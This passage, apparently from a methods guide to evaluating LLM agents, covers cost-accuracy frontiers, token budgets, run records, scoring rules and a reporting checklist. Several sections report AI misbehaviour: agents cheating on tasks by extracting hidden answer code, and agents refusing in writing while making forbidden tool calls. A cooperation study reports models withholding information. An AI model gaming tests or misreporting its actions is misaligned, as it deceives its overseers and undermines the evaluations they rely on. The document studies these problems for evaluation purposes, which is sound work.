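Plotting accuracy against cost makes such comparisons easier. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The four agents below are invented.

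| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A: one answer | 60% | $1 |
| B: one answer, then self-review | 64% | $3 |
| C: vote over five answers | 80% | $5 |
| D: debate between three agents | 78% | $20 |

D is not on the frontier because C is more accurate at a quarter of the cost. A, B and C are on the frontier because switching to a cheaper one of the three always lowers accuracy.

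Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter version that also excludes B. A user could send each task to A or C with equal probability. The average cost would be ($1 + $5) ÷ 2 = $3, the same as B's, but the expected accuracy would be (60% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 70%, six points higher than B's.

A ranking by accuracy alone would put D second. The frontier still needs confidence intervals, because with only 100 tasks, the two-point gap between C and D could easily be chance. The safe conclusion would be that D costs four times as much as C with no detectable gain.

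### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to nine models and nine benchmarks. Its shared evaluation code accepts any agent with a simple Python interface, runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and logs every model call with its tokens and cost. The study took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Model prices ranged from $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1.

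| Benchmark | Task | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Navigating websites | Browser-Use; SeeAct |
| AssistantBench | Web assistance in several steps | Browser-Use |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing computational research | CORE-Agent; generalist |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis and visualisation | SAB Self-Debug |
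| SciCode | Writing scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing real software | SWE-Agent; generalist |
| USACO | Competitive programming | USACO Episodic + Semantic |
| τ-bench (airline) | Customer service | Generalist |

The generalist scaffold uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on each of its three benchmarks. The team ran a second scaffold on τ-bench but discarded the results after the logs showed that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

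Earlier work offered few fair comparisons, since four or more of these models had been run with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. Cost is one reason for such gaps. In this study, the team left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that running it there would cost $20,000.

Higher spending often did not improve accuracy, and the most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one benchmark. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat the generalist scaffold (in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini), but the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. The paper presents this as an effect of the scaffold, but the models also differ,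 so the scaffold may explain only part of the ninefold cost gap.

The team also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the results section reports the weaker finding that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36. If effort made no difference, accuracy would still fall by chance in about half of them. The result is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, but it is a good reason not to assume that a larger reasoning budget will improve accuracy enough to justify its cost.

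By 16 November 2026, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website listed 26,597 runs, but the team had stopped adding new models so it could focus on measuring reliability. The leading entries all use models from 2025, so the site no longer shows which current agents are best. It still shows that agents with the same score can differ widely in cost. On SciCode, o3 with a tool-calling scaffold scored 9.2% for $111.11, while o4-mini with a scaffold that doesn't use tools scored the same for $1.74.

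A higher-scoring run can also cost less. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench for $87.16. Manual grading raised the score to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The best entry with the original CORE-Agent scaffold, which used the older Opus 4.1, scored 51.1% for $412.42.

### Counting tokens in a conversation

Suppose the example evaluation is meant to show that three agents who can talk manage the resource better than one agent planning alone. The lone agent reads the rules and plans every withdrawal in one answer. Assume the prompt has 500 tokens and each message or answer has 300.

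In the group, every turn sends the model the prompt and all earlier messages. Turn t therefore has 500 + 300(t − 1) input tokens, and the 12 turns add up to

input = 12 × 500 + 300 × (0 + 1 + … + 11) = 6,000 + 19,800 = 25,800

output = 12 × 300 = 3,600

| Setup | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| One agent, 12 independent answers | 6,000 | 3,600 | 9,600 |
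| Three agents, 12 turns | 25,800 | 3,600 | 29,400 |

Long conversations get expensive quickly because each message appears in every later prompt. Playing eight rounds instead of four would double the output tokens but multiply the input tokens by 3.7, to 94,800.

If the group beats a single answer, the cause could be the discussion or the twelvefold increase in output. A fairer baseline is twelve independent answers, with a program averaging their planned withdrawals. This baseline uses the same amount of output as the group without any communication, but much less input. Matching the group's total tokens would take about 37 answers (29,400 ÷ 800). Matching its price would take about 22, if input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $5.

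Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that use as many total tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is output as a share of the tokens in one answer, here 300 ÷ 800 = 0.375. The formula assumes that each agent reads only what the others wrote in the previous round. With three agents and four rounds, k = 12 + 3 × 3 × 2 × 0.375 = 18.75, or about 19 answers. When agents read the full history, as in the example, k rises to 37, so the visibility rule alone nearly doubles the size of the matching baseline.

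The baseline doesn't always have to use exactly as many tokens as the group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts the claim that communication helped only if the group beats a baseline that used at least as many tokens, and rejects it if a baseline did as well with no more tokens. If twelve independent answers equal the group's score, no larger baseline is needed. If the group beats those twelve, it must also beat about 37 before the gain can be credited to discussion.

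### Studies with matched budgets

Recent studies apply this idea in different ways, and most find little or no advantage for multi-agent systems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested one agent and five multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts, with the same limit on thinking tokens for each. Thinking tokens are those a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers.

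| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (parallel roles) |

These are averages over four models and two question sets. The multi-agent designs did better only at the smallest limit, which left almost no room for reasoning.

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical explanation. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents write from that context. Then

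I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from. But this guarantees an advantage only if the single agent uses its context perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents did better than one.

Two systems with the same token limit can also use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of about 220 to 290 thinking tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a chain, depending on which of the two systems answered correctly. Authors should therefore report the tokens used as well as the limit.

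Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, limited the tokens a multi-agent system could write instead of matching its total tokens to a single agent's. In their pilot, a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so matching totals would mostly have penalised the multi-agent system for rereading the same prompts. The limit was generous, at four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). The multi-agent system still did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task area, and tied in the other.

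*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) proposed that extra agents help when a single agent scores below about 45%. In Yang and Shi's two combinations clearly below that level, the multi-agent system scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without a token limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. A better-designed multi-agent system might do better, however. In this one, the planning agent couldn't see the tool definitions, and only about a quarter of its orders to change data were carried out exactly as written.

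Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline with several answers. In 53 of these comparisons, the multi-agent system had no advantage over that stronger baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't represent the whole literature.

The same paper includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 exam questions, a debate among five copies scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. When each agent held different facts, debate scored 18.2% and 30 independent answers scored 1.0%, with nearly the same number of tokens. Both results were worse than guessing among the four options, and one agent with all the facts scored 92.5% with only 777 tokens. The agents had a reason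 to communicate when the facts were split among them, but this model did so badly.

Some evidence favours multi-agent systems. At comparable budgets, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several models' answers. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of code with machine-checked proofs, dividing the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but hurt two Claude models and GPT-5. Authors should therefore test a matched baseline with their own model and task instead of relying on a general rule.

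A study of group behavior alone, such as how three agents treat a shared resource, can omit the single-agent baseline. Other teams still need the study's token counts to budget for a replication.

### What to report

The last column gives invented values for one run of the example evaluation.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Total for each agent, including prompts, history and retries | A 7,400; B 8,600; C 9,800 |
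| Cached tokens | The part of each agent's input billed at a lower rate | A 4,200; B 5,100; C 6,000 |
| Output tokens | Total for each agent, including hidden reasoning | 1,200 each |
| Model calls | Number, including retries and any model used for grading | 12 |
| Wall-clock time | Time from start to finish, and which calls ran in parallel | 60 seconds; none in parallel |
| Price | Provider, date and rate for each kind of token | Example AI, 2 September 2026; per million: input $1, cached $0.10, output $5 |
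| Development | Spending on trial prompts and abandoned designs | $9 for 300 trial runs |

Separate counts for each agent show how much each one adds to the cost. Agent C uses about a third more input than agent A because it acts last in every round and has more messages to read.

Providers often charge less for cached tokens, the opening part of a prompt that they have already processed. In the example, each agent's new prompt repeats its previous one and adds the latest messages, so the provider could cache 15,300 of the 25,800 input tokens. A run would then cost 3.0 cents. Charging all input at the full rate would give 4.4 cents, which is 46% too high. Yang and Shi found a similar error of 42% for their Gemini agent. Authors disagree about how to count cached tokens in a total, which is another reason to list them separately.

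Hidden reasoning accounted for 82% of the output tokens in one of Yang and Shi's test runs, so a count based on visible messages would have missed most of the cost.

Wall-clock time depends on the scaffold and on the computers running it. Twelve five-second calls take 60 seconds in sequence, but only 20 if all three agents act at once in each round. In the leaderboard paper, Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timings may not reflect normal use, because running so many tasks in parallel can trigger providers' rate limits.

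Development spending matters because an author can pay once for a better prompt and save on every later run. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to find cheaper prompts for a question-answering agent. The search cut GPT-3.5's cost per task by 53% with similar accuracy, and paid for itself after about 1,350 tasks. A heavily used agent would reach that number quickly, but a small benchmark might have too few tasks to recover the cost.

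### Dollars and tokens

Dollar figures go out of date. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, so an old cost estimate for an o3 agent could be five times too high. Providers may also charge different prices for the same model or offer discounts for bulk requests. If a paper reports token counts and the prices used, with their date, readers can recalculate the cost at current rates.

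Token counts don't have this problem, but they are hard to compare between models. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so the same transcript can have different counts. A token from a large model also costs more to produce than one from a small model. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team measured token use, but for only one when they measured cost in dollars.

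Tokens are the better measure for comparing scaffolds that use the same model, and dollars are better for choosing which agent to buy. Buyers should also check that the benchmark resembles their own use. NovelQA, for example, asks models all the questions about a long novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues found that, in this setup, searching for relevant passages cost half as much as giving the model the whole novel. When users asked their questions one at a time, as they normally would, searching cost less than a twentieth as much.

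## Keeping run records and stating the scoring rules

Even with the settings manifest and token counts for every run, a reader can't tell how the author turned those runs into a score. Two people can report different numbers from the same runs if one leaves out the runs that crashed and the other counts them as failures. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) therefore ask authors to publish the record of each run (which they call a "rollout") together with the rule behind each score. A rollout card has four main parts.

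| Part | What it holds | In the example evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | Everything that happened in the run | Every prompt, message, withdrawal and error, with times |
| View | The fields that one analysis reads | Withdrawals and how the run ended |
| Scoring rule | The procedure that turns the view into a number | Share of runs within the limit, with crashes as failures |
| Drops manifest | The fields and runs that the score left out | Messages, timings and tokens; no runs |

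A score based only on withdrawals can't help someone study how the agents negotiated. The drops manifest lists messages among the fields the score doesn't use, so that person knows to check the full record.

Researchers can use old run records to answer new questions. GAP, a safety benchmark, reports whether agents refuse harmful requests in their written replies. Masters and colleagues used its published data to study the same agents' tool calls without running any agent again. Of 4,855 replies labelled safe, 1,002 (21%) came with a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent had visibly refused in writing.

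Storage is rarely a good reason to discard records. The published τ-bench records take up about 91 kilobytes per run, and detailed logs from MAESTRO, a collection of multi-agent runs, about 4 megabytes each.

### Tracing a failure through several agents

In the rollout-card format, each event records which agent acted and the start and end times. Separate files list which agent had which task, which tasks depended on others, and every status change with its reason. A crash therefore stays in the record as a status change at a known time.

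The format has two gaps that matter for multi-agent work. It has no standard field for a message's recipient, so authors have to add one. It also numbers events within each task rather than across the whole run, so readers may need the timestamps to work out which agent acted first.

Suppose the limit in the example evaluation is 120 units, and one run ends with total withdrawals of 130. In the first round, each agent took 10. The second round went like this:

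| Turn | Agent | Withdrawal | Total | Message | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 10 | 40 | None | n/a |
| 5 | B | 10 | 50 | "70 left for seven turns, so 10 each." | A only |
| 6 | C | 20 | 70 | None | n/a |

All three agents then took 10 units per turn until the end. The run is scored as overuse by the agents, but the record shows a fault in the scaffold. Every agent should have received B's message, and C never did. The author should fix the fault and check the other runs for it. The record shows where the run first went wrong, but C might have taken 20 units even if it had received the message.

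Records can also show a pattern without showing its cause. Masters and colleagues found that failed MAESTRO runs used a median of 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for successful ones. Long discussions may have caused some failures, or harder tasks may have led to both longer discussions and more failures.

### Counting crashed runs

Suppose the author starts 100 runs of the example evaluation. The agents stay within the limit in 72 runs and exceed it in 18, and 10 runs crash before the last round ends.

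| Treatment of the crashed runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 72 ÷ 100 | 72% |
| Drop them | 72 ÷ 90 | 80% |
| Score the withdrawals made before the crash, if all ten were still within the limit | 82 ÷ 100 | 82% |

An author could apply the third rule by accident. If the evaluation code compares only total withdrawals with the limit, it will pass these crashed runs, just as it would pass three idle agents.

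Dropping crashed runs gives a fair estimate only if they would have succeeded as often as the others. This is plausible if the provider's server went down, but less so if long arguments overflowed the context window, since the agents in those runs may have been failing to agree. Replacing crashed runs with new ones has the same effect on average as dropping them, so the author should report the number replaced.

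The rule can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model stays within the limit in 76 runs, exceeds it in 23 and crashes in one. If crashes count as failures, the second model leads 76% to 72%. If the author drops them, the first leads 80% to 77%. Gaps this small could be due to chance, but more runs in the same proportions would not settle the order, because the two rules would still rank the models differently.

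Authors should choose a rule before the first run and publish the counts that let readers apply another one. For the example evaluation, the entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "scoring_rule": "within-limit",
  "code_commit": "7c1e9a4...",
  "reads": ["withdrawals", "final_status"],
  "pass": "four rounds completed; total withdrawals at most 120",
  "crashed_runs": "failures",
  "runs": {
    "started": 100,
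    "within_limit": 72,
    "over_limit": 18,
    "crashed": 10,
    "replaced": 0
  },
  "not_used": ["messages", "timings", "tokens"],
  "score": 0.72,
  "score_without_crashed_runs": 0.80
}
```

### How existing evaluation code treats failures

Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating or training models and agents. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. The team graded each repository by how badly this omission could mislead a reader. One repository handles two kinds of benchmark differently and appears twice, so the grade counts add up to 51.

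| Grade | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Failures change the main score without any notice | 11 |
| 2 | Failures disappear with no visible count | 31 |
| 1 | The code logs failures, but not beside the score | 9 |
| 0 | Failures appear beside the score | 0 |

The same kind of fault can raise a score in one repository and lower it in another. On the question-answering benchmark SimpleQA, OpenAI's simple-evals marks an unreadable response as "not attempted" and divides the correct answers by the attempted ones, so the unreadable response is left out of the calculation. The verifiers training library gives a run zero if its reward function raises an error, which makes a software fault look like poor performance. WebArena's code averages only the tasks that reached the scoring step.

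The team chose the repositories deliberately and included only those whose own code calculates a result, so the audit doesn't measure how often agent papers omit failures. An author using any of these repositories could still count the failures separately and report them.

The same paper lists 37 discrepancies in how published sources measure the same thing: 22 in task success, nine in tokens or cost, and six in timing. The list is weaker evidence about scoring rules than its size suggests, because the paper classes only five of the 37 as two measurements of the same output or request. One of those five compares SWE-agent with Agentless, two scaffolds that used the same model but wrote different patches. The other four concern tokens or cost. The largest gap in task success, 24.6 points, came from changing the prompt template, which changes the model's input and not just the scoring.

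The token discrepancies are clearer. For one request that used cached text, two counting methods gave 130,213 and 260,421 input tokens. A figure labeled only "input tokens" could therefore differ from a reader's own count by a factor of two.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

Masters and colleagues provide better evidence by taking outputs from public archives and changing only the scoring rule.

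| Benchmark | What changed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programs that extract and run the answers | 0.6 |
| GPQA | Programs that extract the answers | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing patches counted as failures or dropped | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
| BrowseComp | Grading by fixed rules or by a language model | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Grading by the final database or by the tool calls | 16.9 |
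| MLE-bench | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

Changing the grader on τ-bench reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One kind of grader checks the final database and the other checks the series of calls, so they can disagree when an agent reaches the right database through unexpected calls. Before choosing a grader, an author has to decide whether the claim is about the result or the procedure.

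On MLE-bench, 34.2% of submissions passed when a pass meant beating the median competitor, and 13.3% passed when it meant winning a gold medal. Both definitions are reasonable, so readers can't tell what a "pass rate" measures unless the paper defines a pass.

The scoring rule mattered less on SWE-bench. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when the team excluded them, so most of its lead remained under either rule. The team selected archives that supported at least two scoring rules, and 20.9 points was the largest difference they found, not a typical one.

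### Runs in which the agent cheats

An agent can also finish a task by cheating, so the author has to decide how to score those runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

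METR published three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon from the same runs. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

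METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so such tasks were already scarce. METR has since updated the suite with much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

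Counting cheating as failure is a sensible default if the score is meant to show what a model can do within the rules. But it can underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so authors should save both with the run records.

The rule also affects comparisons between models, because they cheat at very different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark. Authors should state how they detected cheating, how many runs of each model it affected, and what the score would be under the other rules.

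### Checking whether a record supports a claim

A long record can still lack the one fact that a claim depends on. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a measure called reconstructability, which asks whether a record contains enough evidence to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. The measure covers eight kinds of evidence, including what the agent did, whether it had permission, what a monitor saw, and whether anyone could replay the decision. For each kind,

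r = required items present in the record ÷ required items

A record of permission, for example, needs four items: the action requested, the verdict, the rule applied, and the person or system on whose authority the agent acted. A record with three of them gets 0.75. The main score is the lowest r among the kinds of evidence that the claim needs, so extensive logs of the agent's actions can't compensate for a missing record of its permissions.

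The program Solozobov released is simpler. It scores each of twelve fields 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages the scores, so strong fields can offset weak ones, although some gaps limit the final verdict. Four existing records scored between 0.458 and 0.833. Two from unrelated tasks scored 0.458 but had different gaps, so the list of gaps is more useful than the average. Two of the twelve fields get credit for information that doesn't come from the record.

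Solozobov then tested the program on two versions of an invented billing conversation. The basic version scored 0.542. The other, which added the exact model version, the identity of the scorer and monitor, and the recorded scores, scored 0.667. Under a rule that required a named scorer or monitor, the program blocked the basic version and passed the other.

The test confirms that the program responds when someone adds the fields it looks for. It can't show that these are the right fields, because Solozobov wrote both the conversation and the list of requirements. It also can't show that higher-scoring records help people reconstruct decisions more accurately, or that the agent behaved safely. A stronger test would have outside reviewers reconstruct decisions from records with different scores and compare their accounts with what happened.

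### Withholding full records

Some records contain material that authors shouldn't publish. Masters and colleagues propose that the card state what is missing, why, and which of five forms the release takes: the full record, a redacted record, a record with controlled access, results derived from the record, or only a description of it. The best form depends on what the author needs to protect.

| Reason to withhold | What to publish instead |
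|---|---|
| Private data, such as customers' names and messages | A redacted record that uses the same placeholder for the same person throughout |
| Answers to test questions still in use | The outcome and status of every run, with controlled access to the full records |
| Dangerous content, such as a working cyberattack | Who acted, which tools they used and what resulted, without the technical details; full records for vetted reviewers |

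Replacing each name with its own consistent placeholder, rather than "[removed]", lets readers tell whether two agents were discussing the same customer.

Before publishing, authors should run the scoring code on the redacted records. If the score changes, the redaction removed something the scoring rule needs. Authors can restore a safe version of that field, or publish each run's result and state that outsiders can't recalculate it. The counts of crashed, cheating and excluded runs rarely reveal anything sensitive, so authors can nearly always publish them.

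Disclosing that evidence is missing does not let readers check it. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR disclosed the removals and acknowledged that the report did not make its evidence transparent. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence showed.

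## Checking a published report

Readers can judge only what a paper includes. The checklist below turns the earlier recommendations into 21 items that readers can look for and authors can check before submitting. This combination of items is original to this reference, and no conference, leaderboard or standards body has adopted it.

Every paper should disclose the first twelve items. If authors make a claim that reaches beyond the exact setup they tested, they should also vary the next five, or they can narrow the claim if that isn't possible. The last four items strengthen a report, but authors can't always provide them.

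| Item | Tier | Evidence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and scoring | Must disclose | The claim in one sentence; a formula for every measure |
| 2. Prompts | Must disclose | Full text, with changing parts marked; one complete request |
| 3. Roles and personas | Must disclose | Each agent's model and persona, or a statement that there were no personas |
| 4. Turn order | Must disclose | The rule that sets the order; the rule for conflicting actions |
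| 5. Visibility and history | Must disclose | Who receives what, and when; how the scaffold shortens the history |
| 6. Unreadable replies | Must disclose | What the parser accepts; retries; the action after the last retry |
| 7. Scaffold and framework | Must disclose | Names, with a commit or release number |
| 8. Model and decoding | Must disclose | Exact identifier, run date, temperature, token limits, reasoning effort |
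| 9. Stopping rule | Must disclose | Limits on rounds, steps and time; what the agents know about them |
| 10. Runs and uncertainty | Must disclose | Number of runs and an interval for every condition |
| 11. Failed runs | Must disclose | Numbers started, crashed, excluded and replaced; how each kind counts |
| 12. Cost | Must disclose | Tokens per run; prices and their date |
| 13. Layout | Must vary if general | Two layouts of the prompt or persona with the same wording |
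| 14. Listed actions | Must vary if general | A random or reversed order |
| 15. Turn order | Must vary if general | Two or more orders, with results for each |
| 16. Instructions | Must vary if general | A second, substantially different system prompt |
| 17. Scaffold | Must vary if general | Scores in a second scaffold, if the paper ranks models |
| 18. Code and environment | Disclose if possible | A repository with a commit; an image digest |
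| 19. Run records | Disclose if possible | Full or redacted records, with a note of what is missing |
| 20. Analysis plan | Disclose if possible | A dated plan and a list of departures from it |
| 21. Baselines | Disclose if possible | An idle agent's score; a matched-budget single agent if the claim is that communication helps |

Readers should distinguish "not reported" from "not done". Every experiment has a token limit, even if it is only the provider's default, so a limit missing from the paper is "not reported". "Not done" is a stronger finding and needs support from a statement in the paper or a feature of the design.

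### Review of a cooperation study

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether models help one another when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model work for an invented company for 20 rounds. Each has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of the pieces it holds and submit finished tasks. Agents lose nothing by sending copies, and the prompt tells every agent to maximise the company's total revenue.

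A scripted policy that always asks, shares and submits completed 204 tasks. Of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 161.0. o3-mini completed 102.8, and the more capable o3 completed only 34.4.

| Item | Finding | Details and place in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and scoring | Partly reported | Section 2.5 defines five measures; Appendices A.3 and A.4 calculate one of them differently |
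| 2. Prompts | Mostly reported | A.6 prints the template and A.7 a filled-in example; the template has an "exchange section" whose text does not appear |
| 3. Roles and personas | Reported | One model plays all ten agents (section 3); agents have a number and an employer but no other persona (A.6) |
| 4. Turn order | Reported | Random in each round; actions take effect immediately (2.2) |
| 5. Visibility and history | Partly reported | Sections 2.2 and 2.3 state who sees what; no rule for shortening the history |
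| 6. Unreadable replies | Not reported | The prompt demands valid JSON (A.6); no rule for replies that break it |
| 7. Scaffold and framework | Not reported | No version or commit |
| 8. Model and decoding | Partly reported | Model names (section 3) and "default temperature settings" (A.5); no exact versions, dates, token limits or reasoning effort |
| 9. Stopping rule | Reported | 20 rounds, unlimited actions per turn; agents see the round number and the total (2.2, A.6) |
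| 10. Runs and uncertainty | Reported | Five runs per condition, with 95% intervals (section 3) |
| 11. Failed runs | Not reported | No counts |
| 12. Cost | Not reported | No tokens or prices |
| 13. Layout | Not done | One standard template for all agents (A.6) |
| 14. Listed actions | Not done | The template fixes the order (A.6) |
| 15. Turn order | Varied | Random order (2.2); effect of position not reported |
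| 16. Instructions | Varied | An added three-step protocol (section 6) |
| 17. Scaffold | Not done | One environment for all results (A.5) |
| 18. Code and environment | Not done at publication | The authors plan to release the code (A.5) |
| 19. Run records | Not reported | One example context (A.7) and short excerpts (section 5) |
| 20. Analysis plan | Not reported | No mention of one |
| 21. Baselines | Reported | The scripted policy (2.4); an idle agent would score zero because only submitted tasks count |

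Another team could rebuild most of the game from this, but would have to guess how the game handles invalid JSON. That could matter for GPT-4.1-mini, which submitted only 11% of the tasks it had the information to complete. Some of what the paper treats as a lack of competence may be formatting errors.

Yadav and colleagues also varied settings that aren't on the checklist. They ran games of 10 and 30 rounds (A.3) and groups of 20 agents (A.4), automated one side of the exchange (section 4), and tried a bonus for sharing and reduced visibility (section 6). These are all design changes, not representation changes, so readers can't tell whether o3 would have scored as low with the same instructions in another layout.

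#### Errors that the disclosures reveal

The paper defines pipeline efficiency as the share of completable tasks that agents submit. It reports that efficiency fell sharply when the group grew from 10 agents to 20, and concludes that larger groups coordinate less efficiently. But all eight figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for a group that size. The figures for 10 agents do not follow that formula, so the comparison mixes two measures. The last column below applies the 20-agent formula to 10 agents, using their maximum of about 200.

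| Model | 10 agents, as printed | 20 agents, as printed | 10 agents, tasks ÷ 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.4% | 46.8% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 50.9% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 20.4% | 42.2% |
| o3 | 44.6% | 18.4% | 17.2% |

On the same measure, most of the declines are much smaller and o3 improves slightly. DeepSeek-R1 still loses about half its efficiency.

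Task counts also differ between parts of the paper. o3-mini completes 102.8 tasks per run in the main results but 27.2 in the analysis of the agents' private reasoning. That analysis covers 45 runs, but the baseline has only 40 (eight models with five runs each), so it must include runs from outside the baseline, which the paper doesn't identify.

The filled-in example also needs care because it is probably a composite, not a real log. It records that agent 4 received the Department 3 budget, but the agent's list of information doesn't include that budget. Models could hardly have completed 161 tasks if transfers didn't register.

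#### Conclusions the evidence supports

The results support the claim that o3 completed far fewer tasks than o3-mini in this game with this prompt, since the 95% intervals (34.4 ± 2.6 and 102.8 ± 17.3) are far apart. The results also show that paying agents a small bonus for sharing raised o3's output to 100.0 ± 10.8. All eight models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

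The broader claim that capability doesn't predict cooperation is much weaker. It depends on a correlation of 0.16 across eight models, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Because the study did not test changes to layout or wording alone, the audit card's verdict on the general claim would be "inconclusive".

The evidence that models deliberately withhold information is also mixed. When a program made all the requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17% of the scripted policy's output, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to withholding or delay. But o3-mini still answered 76.5% of requests in that condition. It also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks it could have completed, which is a different failure from withholding information.

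The paper also reports that o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining, although it describes the environment as having no financial framing. But the prompt lists every agent's revenue in dollars. The search pattern used for the count also matches "leverage" as a verb, so the count may include harmless sentences.

### Replicating a negotiation benchmark

Published code may not be enough to repeat a study. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) reran a benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which six parties negotiate over a sports complex. Abdelnabi and colleagues had released their code, but not the specific prompts for an experiment on reasoning steps, such as inferring what the other parties want, so García and colleagues had to work out which of the available prompts belonged to which condition.

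García and colleagues also used GPT-4o Mini instead of GPT-4 for this experiment, so they could check the original conclusions but not the exact numbers. Without any reasoning steps, the agents reached a deal in 3 of 10 runs. With five selections of steps, they succeeded in 7 or 8 of 10. García and colleagues write that this agrees with the original finding that leaving out some steps improves performance. However, the best selection beat the full set by only one run. With that selection, agents also proposed deals below their own minimum in about 11% of rounds, compared with 3% for the full set. The evidence that some reasoning helps is stronger, since the five selections together succeeded in 36 of 50 runs.

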